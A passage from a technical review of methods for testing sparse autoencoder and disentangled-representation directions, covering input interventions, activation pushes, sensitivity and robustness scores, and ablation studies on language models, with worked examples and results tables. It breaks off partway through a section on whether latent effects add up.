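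The evidence for fewer side effects is weaker. Miller and colleagues used two measures to compare the answers before and after the swap. *Text kept* is the share of the original answer's tokens that appear in the same order in the new answer. *Change in latents* measures how differently the two answers use the autoencoder's latents, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Penalty strength | Text kept (higher is better) | Change in latents (lower is better) |
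|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty gave the best results on both measures, but the two milder ones did worse than no penalty. If less overlap reliably meant fewer side effects, the results should improve steadily as the penalty gets stronger. The strongest penalty's gain in text kept is only 0.010, and its 95% confidence interval overlaps slightly with the one for no penalty. With one autoencoder per penalty strength, the differences could also partly reflect variation between training runs.

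The task is also an easy test, because replacing Mike with another name doesn't change the arithmetic. A correct answer after the swap therefore isn't strong evidence that the intervention left other concepts unchanged, a limit Miller and colleagues acknowledge. A harder test would change something the answer depends on, such as a quantity, and check that only the steps using it change.

The method also has a drawback for interpretability. The researchers fine-tuned the language model around the new dictionary, so the resulting directions describe the modified model and may not describe how the original Gemma 2 2B stores the same concepts. This is acceptable for building a model that people can edit, but not for understanding an existing one.

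### When overlap carries information

An orthogonality penalty discourages all overlap, including overlap that may reflect relations between concepts. The weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found in language models is a clear example. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle have cosines of 0.62 between neighbouring days, −0.22 between days two apart and −0.90 between days three apart, so the cosines encode the order of the week. Making all seven directions perpendicular would require seven dimensions and give every pair a cosine of zero, which would erase that order.

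Training can also favour overlap between features that often occur together. Suppose two features are always active together at strength 1, and a tied readout should return 1 for each. Two perpendicular directions of length 1 achieve this. A single shared direction of length 0.71 also works, since each reading is then 0.71 × (0.71 + 0.71) = 1. The sum of squared weights is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so *weight decay*, which penalizes large weights during training, favours the shared direction. The shared direction gives wrong readings only when one feature occurs alone, since both readings are then 0.5.

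Shi and colleagues review toy experiments by Lucas Prieto and co-authors in which correlated features helped to reconstruct each other. With weight decay or too few dimensions, the networks arranged these features in clusters and circles similar to those in language models. This supports the view that correlations in the data influence how directions overlap, but it doesn't establish that language models form their circles for the same reason.

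The effect of a positive overlap therefore depends on the data. In the pentagon of rare, independent features, it causes false readings. Between features that usually occur together, the same overlap can strengthen correct readings and save weight. A penalty on every pair pushes both kinds of pairs apart. The pressure that Costa and Tolooshams describe in tied autoencoders acts only on pairs that are active together, but this doesn't reliably spare meaningful overlap. It would have little effect on the days of the week, which rarely occur on the same token, and would push French and formality apart more strongly if they often occur together.

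Neither the cosine nor the co-activation rate can show whether an overlap is meaningful. For the weekdays, the evidence came from Engels and colleagues' interventions on the circle.

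## Changing the input and watching which directions respond

Cosines and co-activation rates reflect the tester's data, including its correlations. A controlled change to the input can separate properties that usually occur together, such as French and formality. The tester changes one property, holds the rest fixed, and records which directions have different activations. If a text's language changes but its formality doesn't, the activation along a formality direction should stay the same.

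The test also works in reverse. If the tester holds one property fixed and changes everything else, the part of the representation that encodes the fixed property should stay constant. Locatello and colleagues call the first requirement *restrictiveness* and the second *consistency*. The two are equivalent in theory when the properties are independent, but scores based on them agree only weakly in practice.

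### The worst case over the other factors

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores hold one factor fixed and look for code dimensions that stay steady. The *interventional robustness score* measures the largest change that the other factors can cause in a dimension. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, compute it for one code dimension and one factor in five steps:

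1. Choose a value of the factor and average the code dimension over inputs with that value.
2. Keep that value, set the other factors to one particular combination, and average again. Record the distance between the two averages.
3. Repeat for every combination of the other factors and keep the largest distance.
4. Average these largest distances over the values of the chosen factor, weighted by how common each value is. Call the result E.
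5. Find E₀, the largest distance between the dimension's overall average and its value for any combination of factors.

**score = 1 − E / E₀**

A score of 1 means that the other factors never move the dimension. The dimension's final score is its highest score for any factor.

Suppose factor 1 is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and factor 2 has 100 equally common values. A code dimension equals factor 1, except that one value of factor 2 adds 1 to it. When factor 1 is 1, the dimension averages 1.01, and that value of factor 2 moves it to 2, which is 0.99 from the average. The distance is the same when factor 1 is −1, so E is 0.99. The overall average is 0.01 and the farthest value is 2, so E₀ is 1.99. The robustness score is 1 − 0.99/1.99 = 0.50. The modularity score is 0.99, because the dimension carries one bit of information about factor 1 and only 0.08 bits about factor 2.

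Mutual information averages over inputs, so a rare event hardly affects it, while the robustness score depends on the worst case. Scores that compare a dimension with one factor at a time can also miss several small effects that add up. Suter and colleagues found such a case in a network trained on images of simple shapes. One code dimension encoded size and ranked in the top 18% for DCI disentanglement and the top 33% for modularity, but in the bottom 4% for robustness, because changing the shape's orientation or either coordinate of its position also changed the dimension's value considerably.

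Whole networks can change places too:

| Training method | Interventional robustness | DCI disentanglement | Modularity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain variational autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

The network with the highest robustness has the lowest DCI disentanglement, partly because it used only a few of its ten dimensions and the scores give different weights to unused dimensions.

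Five networks are a small sample, but Locatello and colleagues also found, in a much larger comparison, that the robustness score correlated poorly with the others. They suspect this is due to how the score is computed. The maximum in step 3 is one likely cause. Many generated data sets contain each combination of factors exactly once, so the second average in step 2 is taken over a single image, and one badly encoded image can determine the result.

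The robustness score doesn't require new data if the existing data has labels for every factor, but simply grouping the data by label can mislead. Suter and colleagues give the example of a robot trained on 3D-printed objects, with certain shapes printed mostly in certain colours. The average code for red objects then reflects their shapes as well as their colour. They correct for this by reweighting the data to undo the correlation. The correction assumes that no factor causes another, and it needs examples of all the relevant combinations of factor values, whose number grows exponentially with the number of factors.

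### Whether a latent fires on new examples

Nobody can set every factor of a sentence, but a language model can write new texts that share a property and differ in other ways. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use this to test whether a latent fires reliably on its own concept. *Feature sensitivity* is the share of suitable new texts on which the latent fires. The researchers estimate it in four steps:

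1. Search two million tokens of ordinary text for places where the latent fires, and collect 15 snippets. Each includes up to ten tokens on either side of the firing token.
2. Give the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts with the same property.
3. Run the new texts through the language model and the sparse autoencoder.
4. Divide the number of texts on which the latent fires by the total.

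If the snippets all mention watermelons, for example, the new texts should mention watermelons in other settings. The method doesn't use a written description of the concept. When a test relies on one, it is hard to tell whether the latent is unreliable or the description is inaccurate. In early trials, adding automatically generated descriptions also made the new texts less likely to activate the latent.

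Tian and colleagues' main experiment used a sparse autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested scored well, but of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, and 23 had 0.2 or lower. Someone looking only at the texts that activate these latents would see a clear concept, but not that the latents often fail to activate when it is present.

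Ten texts give only a rough score for a single latent. If the texts were independent, a latent that fires on 80% of suitable texts would still score 0.5 or lower about 3% of the time, so chance may explain some of the 82. The same latent would score 0.2 or lower less than once in 10,000 tries, so chance can't explain the 23.

Low sensitivity could also result from generated texts that don't resemble the latent's real examples. To check this, annotators compared texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. The check covered only latents with high interpretability scores, where low sensitivity is most surprising.

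A latent's sensitivity correlated at 0.24 with its interpretability, but at only 0.06 with the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any other. Latents with more distinct directions were therefore no more likely to fire reliably.

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often latents fire. It also appeared in smaller autoencoders of seven designs, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which were designed to avoid problems of scale. At a given dictionary size, autoencoders that allowed more active latents per token had higher sensitivity.

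Feature absorption could explain part of the decline. A larger dictionary has room for additional narrow latents, such as one for algebra alongside one for mathematics. The broader latent would then lose sensitivity, even though the dictionary as a whole still represents the concept.

These averages exclude latents that fired too rarely for Tian and colleagues to collect 15 snippets, and latents that failed on more than 10% of their own shortened snippets. This removed 51% of latents at the smaller dictionary size and 79% at the larger one. The comparison therefore favours common latents that respond to short stretches of text, and it covers a more selective group in the larger dictionaries.

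Sensitivity also does not measure false alarms, so a latent that activates on every text has a sensitivity of 1. The score is useful only alongside a measure of what else activates the latent.

### Latents that move when the presentation changes

A tester can also start from a prompt instead of a latent. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, rewrite a prompt in several ways that are meant to preserve the request, and look for latents that respond. For each latent, they subtract its activation on the original prompt from its activation on each variant. They then compute three quantities:

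- *Magnitude* is the average size of the change, ignoring its sign.
- *Recurrence* is the share of variants on which the latent changes by more than a tiny threshold.
- *Directional consistency* is the share of those changes that go in the more common direction, up or down.

The *redistribution sensitivity score* (RSS) is a rule for selecting latents. From the 400 latents with the largest magnitude, it keeps up to 20 whose recurrence and consistency are both at least 0.8. The average magnitude of the selected latents, MeanRSS, summarizes how strongly the prompt's representation moved.

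With five variants, these thresholds require at least four changes in the same direction:

| Latent | Changes on the five variants | Magnitude | Recurrence | Consistency | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +1, +3, +2, 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Yes |
| B | +2, +1, +3, +2, −1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| C | +3, +3, +3, −3, 0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.75 | No |
| D | +4, −4, +4, −4, +4 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
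| E | +9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 | No |

Latent D moves the most but keeps reversing direction, and latent E responds to only one variant. MeanRSS here is 1.7, the average for A and B. Changing or removing any one variant could not reverse the majority direction of A or B.

Mei and Ma applied the rule to 27 existing sparse autoencoders for eight language models, using 1,000 prompts and six kinds of edit. Each kind came in five versions, with three wordings of each version. Activation scales differ between autoencoders, so the researchers divided each autoencoder's results by its average over the six kinds:

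| Edit | Relative MeanRSS |
|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 1.47 |
| Add a competing task to ignore | 1.34 |
| Add an instruction about how to respond | 1.20 |
| Put the prompt in a labelled format | 1.16 |
| Add punctuation | 0.53 |
| Substitute a word | 0.31 |

MeanRSS averaged 0.87 higher for the four changes to context or presentation than for the two local edits, and it was higher in all 27 autoencoders. But the comparison doesn't match the edits for size. An extra sentence adds more material than an extra comma, and MeanRSS generally rose when the researchers made an edit stronger.

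The selected latents moved in the expected direction on new wordings 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random latents from the same pool of 400. The random figure is well above half partly because these latents can't have negative activations, so a latent that is off on the original prompt can only go up.

Latents chosen for magnitude alone are a harder baseline than random ones. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 4B, the selected latents moved in the expected direction 87.6% of the time, compared with 81.6% for latents chosen for magnitude alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 87.1% and 79.4%. Requiring recurrence and consistency therefore helps, but less than the comparison with random latents suggests.

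A high RSS shows that a latent responds to a change in the input, but a good latent may have a low RSS. When someone adds an instruction to a prompt, a latent for "this prompt contains an instruction" should respond, and a latent for the topic should not. The rule selects the first latent whether or not it is a good one, and passes over the second. In Pythia, much of the response came from attention to the added text. When Mei and Ma blocked that attention, the response fell to less than a tenth of its original size.

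More movement in the latents also does not necessarily make a classifier perform worse. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on the latents of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to separate harmful from benign prompts, then edited the prompts. The selected latents contributed about twice as much to the change in a classifier's score as the latents with the largest weights. But the correlation between movement, measured by MeanRSS, and the loss of confidence in the correct class was only 0.12 for Gemma and −0.03 for Llama. Changes in different latents can cancel out, and a change can push the classifier towards the right answer.

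### Swapping the parts that carry meaning and wording

Paraphrases show which directions respond to wording, but not which respond to meaning. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) compare paraphrases with changes of meaning. They built 1,400 groups of texts, each around one original sentence. For example, the group for "What is the official language of France?" includes a paraphrase about which language holds official status there, a mild change of meaning to a question about the currency, and a strong change to one about a river in South America.

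For each variant, the researchers subtract the original's activation at the final token to get a difference vector Δ. They then look for directions v with a high ratio:

**ratio(v) = average of (v · Δ)² over changes of meaning / average of (v · Δ)² over paraphrases**

Suppose paraphrases typically move the activation by 2 along the horizontal axis and 0.5 along the vertical axis, while changes of meaning move it by 3 horizontally and 2 vertically. The ratio of squared movement from changes of meaning to squared movement from paraphrases is 9/4 = 2.25 for the horizontal axis and 4/0.25 = 16 for the vertical axis. The method therefore selects the vertical axis, even though changes of meaning move the activation further along the horizontal one. Linear discriminant analysis makes a similar trade-off.

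The directions with the highest ratios span the *invariant subspace*. It is called invariant because this part of the activation is supposed to stay the same under paraphrase and change only when the meaning does. Everything perpendicular to it is the *nuisance subspace*, which should contain the effects of wording.

To test the split, the researchers took one part of the activation from a different text in the same group, the donor, and left the other part alone. They then measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

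| Part replaced | Donor is a paraphrase | Donor has a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| Nuisance | 0.138 | 0.114 |

In all nine models in the study, replacing the invariant part had a far larger effect when the donor's meaning differed. Some of that gap may be due to how far the swap moves the activation, because the method picks directions along which changes of meaning move activations further. Comparing swaps that move the activation equally far would separate the effect of distance from the effect of meaning.

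The second row shows that the split is incomplete. Swapping in a paraphrase's nuisance part changed the output over three times as much as swapping in its invariant part, though it should have had little effect if the nuisance part contained only irrelevant wording. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that the nuisance subspace probably still carries some meaning, and describe their method as separating only the dominant directions. Another possibility is that wording legitimately affects the next token, since a model may continue a question differently from a command. The two subspaces are perpendicular by construction, so the angle between them is not evidence that they hold separate information.

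The small number of texts also limits the estimate. The researchers used ten paraphrases and ten changes of meaning to find each group's subspace. Ten paraphrases cover at most ten directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the remaining directions the denominator of the ratio would be zero, so the researchers add a small constant to it. A direction can therefore get a high ratio just because none of the ten paraphrases changed the representation along it.

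### How these tests can mislead

Edits often change more than the tester intended. Translating "you" into French requires a choice between the informal "tu" and the formal "vous", so changing the language can also change the formality. One of Mei and Ma's word substitutions replaces Maya with Olivia in a sentence about buying concert tickets, which changes who bought them. Dasgupta and colleagues discuss a subtler difference between "I saw the man who was holding a telescope" and "I saw the man with a telescope", which could also mean that the speaker used the telescope. Human raters can catch such pairs. A tester can also make only the unwanted change, such as raising the formality without changing the language, and check whether the same directions move.

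Comparing the wrong tokens can make a direction seem to respond to an edit when it has not. If an edit adds a sentence at the start, the tenth token of the new text is a different word from the tenth token of the original. Mei and Ma avoid this by marking a phrase that appears in every variant and reading the activation at its last token. Dasgupta and colleagues read the final token of the whole text, which is a question mark in some paraphrases and a full stop in others, so part of the effect they attribute to wording may come from punctuation. They also averaged over all tokens on four models, and changes of meaning still had larger effects than paraphrases.

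Testing directions on the same variants used to select them makes random changes look like structure. If 400 latents changed on all five variants, each time in a random direction, the probability that at least four of a latent's five changes agreed would be 12/32, so about 150 of the latents would pass Mei and Ma's thresholds. Those latents would change in their chosen direction on at least 80% of the variants used for selection, but on average only 50% of new variants.

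New variants can still closely resemble the old ones. Mei and Ma's figure of 95.2% comes from new wordings of versions that the selection had already used. When they left out one version of an edit during selection and required a response to all four of the others, the figure on the missing version was 89.4%. Dasgupta and colleagues also test on new texts, but these come from the same group, and each group has its own invariant subspace. Their results support a local split around each sentence, but don't show whether any single subspace separates meaning from wording across topics.

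## Pushing activations along a direction and measuring the effect

Changing the input shows which directions respond to a property, but not whether the model uses those directions. To find that out, a tester can change the activation itself and run the rest of the model. For a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text. Record the activation h at one layer and token, along with the model's next-token probabilities.
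2. Replace h with h + αd, where d is a unit vector and α is the length of the push.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the new probabilities.
4. Repeat for larger values of α and plot the change in the probabilities against α.

Most studies measure the change by *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If p is a token's original probability and q is its new one, then:

**KL = Σ p log(p / q)**

The sum runs over all tokens. If two tokens start with probability 0.5 each and the push changes their probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.51.

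The length of a push is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart activations typically are. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pushed activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small by up to 101 units, which is more than the average distance of about 82 units between activations of unrelated tokens at that layer. The layer matters because an early push passes through more computation before it reaches the output. Token position also matters, since attention can carry a change at one token to later tokens. The choice of comparison direction has misled researchers most.

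### A fair direction for comparison

To show that a direction is special, a tester has to compare it with ordinary directions. The simplest baseline is an *isotropic* random direction, which is equally likely to point anywhere. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so an isotropic push mostly moves an activation along directions in which activations rarely vary.

This caused a false alarm about sparse autoencoders in 2024. Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and the model's predictions changed much more than when he moved the activations the same distance in an isotropic random direction. The errors looked "pathological", as if autoencoders lost the information that mattered most for the model's predictions.

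Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had tried a more realistic baseline the same year. They drew random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations and pushed towards them. However, a push from h towards a target t also removes part of h. After a fraction s of the distance, the activation is:

**(1 − s)h + st**

Every feature in the original activation has shrunk by the fraction s. Pushing along a latent's decoder direction doesn't do this, so the comparison is unfair. Lee and Heimersheim therefore compared five directions:

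| Direction | How to construct it | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Pick a random direction | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | Go from h towards a random point with realistic mean and covariance | Yes |
| Real difference | Go from h towards another real activation | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | Subtract one such random point from another | No |
| Real mixture | Subtract one real activation from another, neither of them h | No |

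Directions that subtract the original activation changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures, and covariance-matched mixtures changed it more than isotropic directions. Real and covariance-matched mixtures had almost the same effect, although Heimersheim and Mendel had found that pushes towards real activations had more effect than pushes towards random points. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that the subtraction probably influenced the earlier result. The subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because both of the earlier directions subtracted the original activation.

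With the mixtures as baselines, the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusual. At layer 6, they changed the output about as much as a covariance-matched push of the same length, though the match was worse at some other layers. The new baseline removes the evidence that autoencoders lose especially important information, but the errors still change the model's predictions as much as before.

The same baseline weakens a common argument for sparse autoencoders, that their directions must be meaningful because the model is sensitive to them. All the decoder directions that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than isotropic ones, but some had less effect than covariance-matched mixtures. Autoencoders with fewer active latents per token had more influential directions. Surprisingly, autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output did not have more influential directions than ordinary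 ones. These results are averaged over about two million tokens, which can hide differences in the shapes of individual curves.

### Flat regions around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that small pushes away from a real activation hardly affected GPT-2's final layer, while larger ones changed it suddenly. They called the region where pushes had little effect an *activation plateau*. They found no plateaus around random points with realistic mean and covariance.

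Superposition may explain this, because a threshold that removes false readings also removes the effect of small pushes. At (1, 0) in the plane with three features at 120 degrees, only feature 1 is active, and the reading of feature 2 is −0.5. Pushing along the direction of feature 2 raises that reading by one unit per unit of push, so its thresholded value stays at 0 until the push reaches 0.5. An output that depends only on feature 2 therefore stays flat until then and rises afterward.

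For a small push in a smooth model, KL divergence grows with the square of the push's length, so every KL curve starts out flat, and this flat start can be mistaken for a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the distance between the final-layer activations with and without the push. For small pushes this distance normally grows in proportion to the length, which makes a plateau easier to see.

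Giglemiani and colleagues used plateaus to test whether an activation is just a "bag" of latents. They built synthetic activations by replacing the active latents of a real activation with others and keeping the original strengths. In the simpler version, each replacement was about as rare as the latent it replaced. In the structured version, they matched the rarity of the strongest latent, then chose the other latents so that their cosine similarities to the strongest one matched those in the real activation.

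They first pushed real activations at layer 1 towards different targets and recorded where the final layer changed fastest:

| Target | Average length of push at the steepest rise |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Structured synthetic activation | 21.7 |
| Simple synthetic activation | 24.8 |
| Covariance-matched random point | 26.2 |

The structured targets came close to the real ones. They had an advantage over the simple targets partly because the simple targets were further from the starting points. The gap narrowed when the researchers measured each push relative to the distance to its target.

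They then reversed the test by starting at each kind of activation and pushing towards a random point. Real activations had the strongest plateaus, followed by the structured synthetic activations and then the simple ones. Reconstruction error explained little of the difference between the real and structured activations. Real activations therefore have some structure that matching the rarity, strength and cosine similarities of the latents doesn't reproduce. One candidate is which latents occur together, since the synthetic activations may combine latents that never occur together in real ones.

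These experiments used GPT-2 small on texts of only ten tokens. The results fit the idea that networks correct small errors, but they don't identify the mechanism or show that it protects individual features.

### What a flat response can show

A flat response shows that pushing a given activation a given distance along a direction barely changes the measured output. It doesn't show that the direction is separate from the others, or even that it has no effect on the model.

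In the plane, the reading of feature 2 stays flat up to a push of 0.5, although its direction overlaps with that of feature 1. The same push immediately lowers the reading of feature 1, from 1 to 0.75. A tester who measures only an output that depends on feature 2 would miss this drop. The flat response also depends on the starting point. If feature 2 is already active at strength 1 alongside feature 1, the same push immediately raises the reading of feature 2.

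A confident model can also produce a flat curve. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and a push changes the difference between their scores by 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.02 if each token starts with a probability of 0.5, but less than 0.001 if one starts with a probability of 0.99, because the probabilities then hardly change.

A steep response is also unreliable evidence that a feature is important, because a push can have a large effect by moving the activation to a point that never occurs in normal use. Before interpreting a steep or flat response, a tester should repeat the push from several starting points, use inputs on which the model is uncertain, and compare the curve with those for covariance-matched directions.

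### Equal lengths, unequal effects

Matching the length of two pushes seems to make them comparable. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, used this control to ask whether a model depends more on where an activation points or on how long it is. For an activation h and a push of length δ, they either rescale h or rotate it:

- **Rescaling** multiplies h by 1 + δ/|h| or 1 − δ/|h|.
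- **Rotation** turns h through an angle of arccos(1 − δ²/(2|h|²)) in a random direction and keeps its length.

If |h| is 20 and δ is 5, rescaling multiplies the activation by 1.25 or 0.75, while rotation turns it by about 14 degrees. The researchers applied these changes to every token at each of layers 8 to 15 in Pythia 410M. They measured the loss, which rises as the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. Without any change, the loss was 4.11.

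| Length of push | Increase in loss from rescaling | Increase in loss from rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 |

Rotation did far more damage than rescaling, especially at short lengths. But the ranking can reverse when a different output is measured, as it did in a test of grammar. The unmodified model preferred the sentence with correct subject–verb agreement in 89.5% of pairs. Rescaling by 5 units reduced this to 69.1%, while rotating by 5 units reduced it only to 87.9%.

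Pushes that start at the same length can also end up at different sizes. When the researchers used a length of 5 at each of eight layers, the final-layer activation moved by 124 units after rotation and by 39 after rescaling. Some of that growth comes from repeating the change at each layer, but both kinds were repeated equally, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference.

The result also doesn't extend to every model. In TinyLlama 1.1B, rescaling increased the loss about five times as much as rotation did at short lengths. Vardhan and Teja suspect the cause is its normalization layers, which differ from Pythia's. That can't fully explain the difference, because both kinds of normalization remove the overall scale of their input. Whether direction matters more than magnitude therefore depends on the model and the output.

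### Measuring length by its effect on the output

Instead of matching pushes by their length in raw coordinates, a tester can change the definition of length. For a small change δ in the activation, the KL divergence is approximately:

**KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ**

F is the *Fisher information matrix*. Each token's log probability has a gradient with respect to the activation, and F is the average of that gradient times its own transpose, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. F acts like an inner product under which the length of a change to the activation reflects how much it affects the predictions. It depends on the model's response, whereas whitening depends on how the data are spread. F also changes from one activation to the next, so the same direction can be long on one input and short on another.

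Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, tested whether ordinary distance misses these differences. They paired paraphrases with edits that changed the meaning, matching them so that both moved the activation by the same distance to within 10%. The change of meaning affected the predictions at least twice as much as the paraphrase in 24.1% of matched pairs for Mistral, 17.1% for Gemma, 12.6% for Qwen and 5.8% for LLaMA.

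These rates show that equal distances can have unequal effects, but the rates are modest. In about three-quarters of the Mistral cases, the change of meaning did not have twice the effect of the paraphrase. The count also leaves out cases in which the paraphrase had the larger effect.

Tanvir and Zhong then used F to find directions that affect the predictions more around changes of meaning than around paraphrases. Dasgupta and colleagues had looked for directions along which activations move more under changes of meaning, whether or not the model uses those directions. The two methods produced almost unrelated subspaces. The average cosine between matched directions was 0.06–0.07 in the language models, compared with about 0.05 for two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space.

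Replacing the Fisher-based part of a text's activation with the same part from a paraphrase changed the predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.003. Using the part from a text with a different meaning changed them by 3.79. Replacing the rest of the activation with that of the different text still changed them by 2.04, so the 16 directions in the Fisher-based part hold only some of the information about meaning. These averages cover seven language models but only three groups of texts.

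### Random pushes as a guide to steering

*Steering* means adding a vector to activations to shift a model's behaviour, and it works much better at some layers than at others. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) examined whether the response to random pushes helps explain why. At each layer, Billa added ten random vectors, each 1% as long as the activation, and divided the change in the model's output scores by the length of the push. λ is the average of these ratios.

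In Gemma 2 2B, steering worked better at layers with a lower λ. Across five types of task, the rank correlation between λ and the steering effect was −0.71. A layer that amplifies random noise may also make the effect of a deliberate push less predictable.

Layer depth could also explain the correlation between λ and steering success. A push at a late layer has fewer layers left to amplify it. For arithmetic, λ fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24. Steering in these experiments also worked mainly at late layers. Billa's main predictor of steering success is a different quantity, the accuracy obtained by applying the model's output layer directly to an intermediate activation. Its correlation with steering success was 0.51 after controlling for depth. Without a similar control, the correlation for λ is weak evidence that sensitivity itself determines where steering works.

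Billa also found that a trained linear probe classified a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, even though steering at early layers had no effect on the output.

### Which parts respond to a push

KL divergence measures how much the output changes but not which concepts change. An autoencoder makes this easier to check, because its encoder can translate the changed output back into a code. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, use this to find out which code dimensions respond when one of them changes:

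1. Draw a code z, decode it into an image, and encode the image again.
2. Replace code dimension j with a new random value, leave the others alone, and decode and encode again.
3. Record how much each dimension k differs between the two new codes.

The *latent response matrix* summarizes the differences over many draws:

**Mⱼₖ² = ½ × average squared difference in dimension k after changing dimension j**

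The mean squared difference between two independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2, so the factor of ½ makes Mⱼⱼ equal 1 when the encoder recovers the new value exactly. If Mⱼⱼ is near 0, changing dimension j has no effect that the encoder can detect. A large off-diagonal entry means that changing one dimension also changes another. For example, if two dimensions store the cosine and sine of an angle, changing either one should change both, which suggests treating them as a single part.

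The method depends on a flat region that training creates by design. A variational autoencoder adds noise to each code during training, but its decoder must still reconstruct the original image. The decoder therefore learns to ignore small changes to the code, and encoding its output again removes most of the noise.

When the true factors are known, a variant shows which factor each dimension controls. The tester collects inputs that differ in only one factor, sets dimension j to values from their codes, and measures the response. If dimension j encodes only shape, its values hardly differ among inputs that vary only in colour, so the response is close to 0. The *causal disentanglement score* is the sum of each dimension's largest response to any factor, divided by the sum of all responses.

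| | Response to factor 1 | Response to factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code dimension 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Code dimension 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Here the score is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8. With two factors the lowest possible score is 0.5, so rescaling to a 0-to-1 range gives 0.6. The DCI disentanglement score for the same four numbers was 0.325.

The score's main advantage is that it tests the decoder. A code dimension can correlate with a factor even if the decoder ignores that dimension, and scores based only on the encoder would count that correlation. But this score relies on the encoder to measure changes, so it misses any change the encoder can't detect.

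### Does a latent always have the same effect?

A tester can compare a language model's *logits*, the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities, since it has no encoder to turn its output back into an activation. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded the change in all the logits each time. They then calculated the average cosine similarity between these vectors of changes. An average close to 1 means that removing the latent shifts the logits in nearly the same direction across those contexts.

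The researchers tested two groups of latents from three sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. *Value-like* latents came from a RAVEL task about which country a city is in. *Pointer-like* latents were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task that the prompt defines, such as copying whatever word followed an earlier phrase.

Consistent effects were rare in both groups. Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like latents had a single output direction. Among the value-like latents with enough data, the counts were 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 in the three autoencoders. The value-like latents showed looser structure more often, with effects concentrated in a few directions for 14% to 36% of them, depending on the autoencoder.

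The model still relied on the pointer-like latents. Removing nine of them together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average. Their varied effects are also to be expected, since a latent that helps the model copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. An inconsistent output direction is therefore not evidence that a latent mixes several concepts.

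The value-like result is harder to interpret. In one autoencoder, the selection method chose 12,900 of about 65,000 latents. A fifth of the dictionary is unlikely to represent countries, so some of the inconsistency may come from latents that have little to do with the task. Hoang and colleagues also used only one layer of one model, and at most 64 contexts per latent.

### Do separate effects add up?

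If two latents affect the output independently, changing both should change it by the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model's score for an answer is 0 when both latents are removed. Restoring the first raises it to 0.4, restoring the second raises it to 0.3, and restoring both raises it to 0.9. The *interaction* is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.2.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) extend this test to 16 latents at a time. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents and keep or remove each one at random. The rest of the activation stays the same, including the part the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. There are 65,536 possible subsets, so they sample 384. They use 256 of these to fit a model that adds up the latents' individual effects, then test it on the other 128.

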